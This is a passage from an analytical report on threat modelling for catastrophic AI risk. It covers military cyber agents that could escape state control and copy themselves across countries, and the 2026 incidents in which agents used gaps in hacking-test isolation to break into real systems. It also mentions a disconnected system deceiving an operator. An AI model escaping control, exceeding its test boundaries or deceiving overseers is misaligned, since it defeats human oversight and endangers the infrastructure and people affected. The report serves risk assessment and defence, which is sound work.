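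Overlap can also change which safeguard is best. Suppose one safeguard lowers the largest of the three risks in the table from 20% to 15%, while another lowers each of the three by 3 percentage points. If the catastrophes are mutually exclusive, the first safeguard reduces the combined chance from 45% to 40% and the second reduces it to 36%. If they are nested, the first reduces the combined chance from 20% to 15% and the second only to 17%. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards on the AI model itself, such as protecting it from theft, could reduce many risks at once. Ranking risks one at a time doesn't show this advantage.

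### When lesser harms combine

Risks can also make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how harms that are each survivable could together become catastrophic. The model makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, wider access to biological weapons, accidents and unemployment;
- these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone;
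- the total will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions exclude a sudden AI takeover, but the catastrophe he considers is still existential, as in Carlsmith's argument.

An invented example shows how one harm can make another worse. A cyberattack cuts off a region's electricity for three days and causes $2 billion in damage. A false rumour that repair crews are looting homes would cause $100 million in damage on an ordinary day. During the blackout, the rumour leads residents to block the roads, so repairs take nine days and the blackout costs $6 billion. The two harms would have cost $2.1 billion separately, but together they cost $6.1 billion. If hospitals had only five days of generator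 fuel, the additional deaths could matter more than the financial damage.

Preventing the rumour in this example would save $4.1 billion, 41 times the damage it does on its own, but a ranking that considers each harm separately would put the rumour near the bottom. Disinformation can weaken the response to almost any emergency, so it might deserve more attention than its own chance of causing a catastrophe suggests.

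Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further work. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, because several of the harms already exist. For example, he mentions that the WannaCry worm cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. But the existence of these harms does not show that they multiply one another, and a loss of that size is far from one that humanity could never recover from.

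Harms can also limit each other. A long blackout would stop many people from seeing false posts, and a smaller disaster might persuade a government to fix weaknesses before a larger one. Bales focuses on how things could go wrong and sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence. This focus is reasonable when searching for failures but would bias an estimate of their probability.

The 24 risks in the Delphi study form 276 pairs, and more than two risks can interact at once, so nobody could estimate every interaction. Analysts could instead look for harms that weaken something many responses depend on, such as electricity, communications or trust in officials. They would then need to estimate only how each harm affects those few things.

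### Military cyber agents

Military hacking tools could connect the cyberattack and loss-of-control pathways. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that a state could lose control of one. The threat actor would then change from a human to an AI system. The danger comes from how software spreads, so it does not require an AI far more capable than people.

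States have reasons to build such agents and aim them at essential services. They could coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. An agent that retaliates automatically after an attack has destroyed or cut off its government could also deter enemies, much as proposed systems for automatic nuclear retaliation would. Such a deterrent might appeal most to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could lead governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

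Losing control of a cyber agent could be much worse than losing control of an armed robot, which eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software can copy itself to computers in many countries, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar conclude that a local accident could become a global emergency.

They answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too unreliable to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks follow well-defined rules, which makes them easier to navigate than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice files as large as an AI model moving between networks, but past thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without being detected in time. They also doubt that an international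 ban would work, because states can easily hide cyber weapons and would have to reveal their methods to prove compliance.

The reply about worms is weaker than it looks. WannaCry and NotPetya spread easily partly because each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on ordinary computers. A capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power, so it could not run on most of the machines a worm can infect. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running one model across many distant computers would make it slow and unreliable, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

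When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought the systems of the time were weakest at making decisions independently during the final stage of an attack. The hacking tests and incidents of 2026 have since made the capability more credible, but are weak evidence that such an agent could survive attempts to remove it.

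Dubber and Lazar give no probability, so their scenario can't be ranked numerically. It would also be hard to classify in the Delphi study, where it could count as weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities or misalignment, and experts in each field might leave it to the others. Some of the proposed safeguards are easier to rank than the scenario. Manual controls at power stations and water plants, and barriers between their networks, would limit the damage from criminals, hostile states and escaped agents, so they would be worth having even if nobody built a military cyber agent.

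## Using a threat model and checking whether it is sound

Once a company or government has chosen which risks to address, it can use a finished threat model to decide which tests to run, which safeguards to add and when to stop a release. In the earlier example of ransomware attacks on manufacturers, 75 groups with access to a new AI system made six attempts a year, and the estimated damage was:

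75 × 6 × (0.42 × 0.25 × 0.5) × $20 million = $472.5 million a year

Suppose a regulator won't accept estimated damage above $400 million. The chance of taking over an administrator's account could be from 0.2 to 0.3, which would put the estimate between $378 million and $567 million. The chance of locking the production systems could be from 0.45 to 0.55, which would put the estimate between $425 million and $520 million. Testers should examine the account step first, because only that result could bring the estimate below the limit.

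The same calculation can compare safeguards. If the developer checked its customers' identities and kept out 20 of the 25 groups the system had attracted, the damage would fall to $346.5 million. If it instead lowered the chance of entering a network from 0.42 to 0.36 by blocking requests for fraudulent emails, the damage would fall only to $405 million.

A rule for stopping has to allow for uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI, gives an example of a suitable limit: less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage a year. The point estimate of $472.5 million is below that amount, but the ranges used earlier for attempts and losses give about a 28% chance of exceeding it, so the developer would have to add safeguards or hold back the system.

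Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current risk models give only a lower bound on risk, because they leave out scenarios. A lower bound can be enough to choose between safeguards, or to justify stopping if it already exceeds the risk limit. But it cannot justify a release, because the missing scenarios might push the total over the limit.

### A capability threshold in use

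Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which concern what a system can do, rather than risk thresholds, which concern how likely and severe the harm is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A system reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

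In the version of the framework that SaferAI reviewed, OpenAI committed to halting further development at critical thresholds, but described the required security measures in detail only for the High level. A reader could not have worked out from that version which measures would be enough for OpenAI to continue developing a system like GPT-6 Astra, which has reached the Critical level.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, finds several weaknesses in the industry's thresholds. Developers treat them as yes-or-no cutoffs, so two systems that pose almost the same risk can get different safeguards. Words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" are open to interpretation. For instance, completing one of the UK AISI's undefended test networks does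 not show whether a system can attack a "reasonably" protected target. Thresholds also often don't make clear whether the user is a novice or an expert, although a system that barely helps one might greatly help the other.

A few developers have used numbers in their thresholds. The AI company Magic sets its threshold partly at a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested that a system might be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this measure, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish. Such numbers make a threshold easier to check, but they don't measure how much damage would follow.

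### The Berkeley risk threshold

Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley propose instead using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of crossing a risk threshold. Their sample threshold covers AI whose knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change how attackers work. A system crosses it if the change outpaces defenders' ability to prevent attacks and recover from them, or if the threat shifts rapidly or dramatically. They concede that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise, and they regard the method as their main contribution.

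They divide the threshold into six parts, such as reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers information or access. Their case study follows one kind of social engineering, phishing. The variables include:

- how well the AI writes;
- how credible the fraudulent message is;
- who the attacker is;
- how many messages the defences detect;
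- how quickly defenders adapt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society will accept up to a 20% chance of successful phishing attacks more than doubling within a year. Analysts think there is a 60% chance that a new system writes expert-level messages and, independently, a 70% chance that defenders adapt quickly. If the messages are expert-level and defenders adapt slowly, the chance that attacks more than double is 50%. It is 10% if only one of these problems occurs and 2% if neither does. The overall chance is:

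(0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.15

| What analysts know | Chance that attacks more than double | Within the 20% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the estimates above | 15% | Yes |
| Tests confirm expert-level messages | 22% | No |
| Evidence also shows that defenders adapt quickly | 10% | Yes |

The risk falls by more than half from the second row to the third, although the AI system stays the same. A capability threshold would not detect that change, or the opposite one, in which defenders fall behind while the AI stays the same.

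The network can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations. If an expert thinks that 30% of a certain kind of message will succeed, and the analysts give her opinion the weight of 20 cases, her estimate counts as 6 successes in 20. If they then observe 30 successes in 80 real cases, the combined estimate is 36 in 100, or 36%. The weight given to the opinion matters most when there are few real cases.

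Better data will not solve every problem. Jackson and colleagues warn that the industry may overstate threats such as phishing in its reports to increase demand for security products. The 20% limit in the example is also a judgement about what people should have to accept. Most of those people have no control over the technology, and public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards.

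### Combining prohibitions with probabilistic limits

A probabilistic limit always permits some chance of harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that some outcomes call for a stricter rule. Jackson and colleagues summarise the proposal as combining "deterministic guarantees" for categorically unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. Supporters of such red lines take inspiration from the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons rather than set an acceptable level of use.

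A government could prohibit AI systems from launching nuclear weapons and separately limit the expected losses from AI-assisted fraud. Engineers could enforce the prohibition by keeping AI systems disconnected from the launch controls. No such barrier exists for fraud, so officials would have to estimate the losses and compare them with the limit. The prohibition would need a threat model too, because a disconnected system might still deceive the officer who operates the controls.

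Prohibitions make most sense where a risk estimate could be wrong by more than any sensible margin allows for. If analysts put the chance of human extinction at one in a million but could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, the true figure might be 1%. But nobody can guarantee how a general-purpose system will behave in every situation, so a developer that had to prove extinction impossible could only stop work or claim a certainty it did not have. Prohibitions therefore seem most practical when they apply to specific actions or connections that an inspector can check.

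### How well developers do it

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not using methods that others have already written down.

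SaferAI bases 40% of a company's risk modelling score on whether the company publishes risk models for all the risks it covers, 40% on its method and 20% on checks by outsiders.

| Company | Published models | Method | Outside checks | Risk modelling overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
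| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% |

The other seven companies scored between 4% and 15%. Meta did best because it describes a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome and the abilities that would make it possible. xAI sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity for its risk models, and none had more than a token commitment to revising them after adversarial tests.

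A company can describe a threat well without planning a good response to it. xAI came second for risk modelling but last for risk treatment, at 5%, because it wrote little about the safeguards it would use. No company scored above 50% on stopping development when safeguards prove inadequate. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. No company set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

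The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company could do more in private, or fail to do what it promised. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document, although it had committed to sharing test results. SaferAI also develops quantitative risk models and helped write the framework of one company it scored, G42. Its criteria favour the kind of modelling it recommends, so commitments missing from the frameworks are more informative than small differences in score.

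Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company had also said that it would update its safety arguments, but now says that it might do so if necessary. In August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and wrote that it may give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

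Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The scores above are for version 2.2. Unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change. Without such reasons, outsiders cannot dispute a company's reasoning and must guess whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

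### Backtesting against incidents

Backtesting means giving a risk model the information available before a certain date and comparing its estimates with what happened afterwards. The ransomware example implies that most years should have between 14 and 33 successful attacks. If investigators found 60, the estimate would have failed. An estimate of 5 to 200 would have included 60, but it would also be a failure, because the range is so wide that almost any likely count would fit it.

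In their Berkeley report, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a network can predict known campaigns. In one campaign, which security researchers called "vibe hacking", a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In another, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Reviewers should also test the network on periods when little happened, because a network that always predicts an attack would pass a test that used only attacks.

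Poor records limit this check. Reports of the same incident can give very different figures for the losses, and public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped an attacker. There are no outcomes to compare for catastrophes, so reviewers can only check individual steps, for example against uplift studies.

### A dated log of assumptions

A risk model contains assumptions about how often attackers try, what skills they need and how well defences work. Participants in the workshop proposed recording each one with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that analysts can see which to revisit when something changes. An invented log for the ransomware example might include these entries:

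| Assumption | Last checked | Evidence | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group makes six attempts a year | March 2026 | Two incident databases | Investigators publish a new count |
| AI needs human help to take over an account | January 2026 | Tests on an undefended network | A developer releases a stronger system |
| Staff take a day to react | No date | One expert | Nobody has decided |

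The third entry fails because nobody knows how old it is or what would prove it wrong. The second fails if a stronger system has appeared since January and nobody has repeated the tests. A real example is GovAI's survey on computer worms, which predates Claude Mythos.

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update threat models, but generally thought that new evidence should trigger a revision. A fixed yearly review would be too slow after a major release and a waste of effort when nothing had changed. Evidence-triggered revisions can be combined with an annual check, which would catch changes that nobody noticed.

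### Saturated indicators

A test is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it. If three successive systems solve 38, 39 and 40 of 40 tasks, their scores are little help in judging how much more capable the third one is. Evaluators can recognise this failure when scores on the test stop rising while other tests still show progress.

Saturation is a particular problem for SaferAI's method, in which experts estimate the risk for tasks of increasing difficulty. Once a system can solve the hardest task, the estimate can't rise further, even if later systems are more capable. Analysts then need harder tasks and new expert estimates. Scores can also mislead before this point if a developer trains a system to do well on a specific test.

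Even a good score is hard to use if the test conditions aren't reported. The Berkeley researchers want the design, scoring and difficulty of tests to be clear and preferably open to inspection. For a threat model, a report of the result also needs to state which tools the system had, how skilled its user was, how many attempts it made, whether safeguards were switched on and whether anyone was defending the target. Without those details, an analyst can't tell which step of the chain the result supports.

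### Steps without evidence

A reviewer can label each step by whether its estimate comes from an experiment, past incidents or expert opinion. Relying on expert opinion alone can be acceptable, since some steps have no other evidence. A step is a concern if it rests on one person's guess and a small error in that guess would reverse the decision.

Reviewers can look for such steps by varying each estimate and checking how much the result changes, as in the ransomware example. They can also calculate Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If account takeover is the most important input under one group of experts' estimates and the least important under another's, the model is of little help in deciding where to defend. A ranking that stays the same across groups is better, but the groups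 could also agree because they share a mistaken belief.

Analysts need to label estimates from language models separately. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when an AI system helps assess the risks of systems like itself. As AI becomes more capable, its answers could also become biased in ways that analysts can't easily detect, particularly where there are few real cases to compare them with.

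### Missing scenarios and the test incidents of 2026

A threat model is missing a scenario if a plausible catastrophe or an actual incident fits none of the scenarios it lists. The 2026 break-ins by AI systems during OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests are a useful case to check, because the danger came from tests that were meant to measure it.

Published work had anticipated parts of this. OpenAI's framework tracked whether systems could undermine safeguards or copy themselves. Barrett and colleagues had listed supervisors who misjudge a system and AI that acts too fast for its supervisors, although their analysis covered systems already in operation. Soares had mentioned the accidental deployment of a dangerous system. But SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios all begin with human attackers, and Carlsmith's main argument concerns systems that people deploy. None of these works described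 how a faulty safety test could lead to a break-in at a real company. Someone else may have, perhaps in an unpublished document.

One likely reason for the gap is that analysts used tests to put numbers on existing chains, not to find new ones. Developers' frameworks also gave them little help in noticing the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies between 0% and 10% on their processes for identifying unknown risks.

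The missing chain is simple to draw. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 hacking tests a year, one test in 500 has a gap in its isolation, and agents use the gap to reach a real system 10% of the time:

2,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.4 breaches a year

If the developer then runs 20,000 tests with more capable agents that use half the gaps, it should expect 20 breaches a year, even though its engineers make mistakes no more often than before. The gaps may also cluster, because one wrong setting can affect hundreds of tests.

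Realistic tests, with working tools and many connected computers, give evaluators better evidence than written questions do, but they also give an agent more of what it would need to attack a real system. A threat model for the tests themselves would help a developer decide how much to isolate each one.

### What the 22 experts disagreed about

The workshop brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues describe several unresolved questions but do not report how many participants held each view.

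The experts disagreed about how much detail a risk model should contain. A detailed model can represent how steps affect one another, but some doubted that the available data justified that much detail. Precise results from weak data could look more reliable than rough ones. The right amount of detail may depend on the decision. A company choosing between two safeguards needs to know how each affects particular steps, while an early warning may need only an estimate to the nearest factor of ten.

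They also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Skilled forecasters might replace some of the scarce specialists, but may lack the technical knowledge to judge individual steps in an attack. Language models are cheaper, and some participants wanted to find out whether they could do the work. Others were concerned that there is little evidence that the models' answers are accurate. Even accurate answers might not persuade policymakers, who tend to give more weight to human experts.

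The hardest disagreement was about what counts as adequate validation. Analysts normally check a model against outcomes, but they build these models to prevent the outcomes they would need for that check. Participants suggested partial checks, such as testing single steps, but did not settle how many a model must pass before anyone relies on it.

Some participants argued that AI developers should produce at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should be able to challenge those models with independent information. There was a clear warning against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it had sold services. Participants also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. But governments have been able to press the panel towards cautious conclusions, and AI companies would have similar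 reasons to prefer low estimates of risk.

### Publishing a model without helping attackers

Outsiders can check a threat model only if they can see it, but criminals could also use a detailed attack chain to learn which steps are hardest and where AI would help them most. If a developer keeps everything secret, it could adjust an estimate until a system passes, and nobody outside would know.

Workshop participants favoured releasing information in tiers. The public could see the general conclusions, while trusted technical bodies could see the detailed scenarios and numbers. In the ransomware example, a developer could publish the three steps, the total range and the kind of evidence behind each estimate. It could share the methods attackers might use to take over accounts, and the success rate of each, only with approved reviewers. Participants suggested that the structure of a model is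 often more useful to others than its exact values, which are more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

Publishing the structure alone would not let the public check whether the numbers were right. A developer could reduce this problem by giving its estimates to an independent body before a release, so that reviewers could later compare them with what happened. The body would need to be free to report its findings. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's review committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

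Developers may also stay silent about a danger they can't yet fix because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A similar system for AI could collect near misses from safety tests, including cases where an agent found a way out but did no harm.
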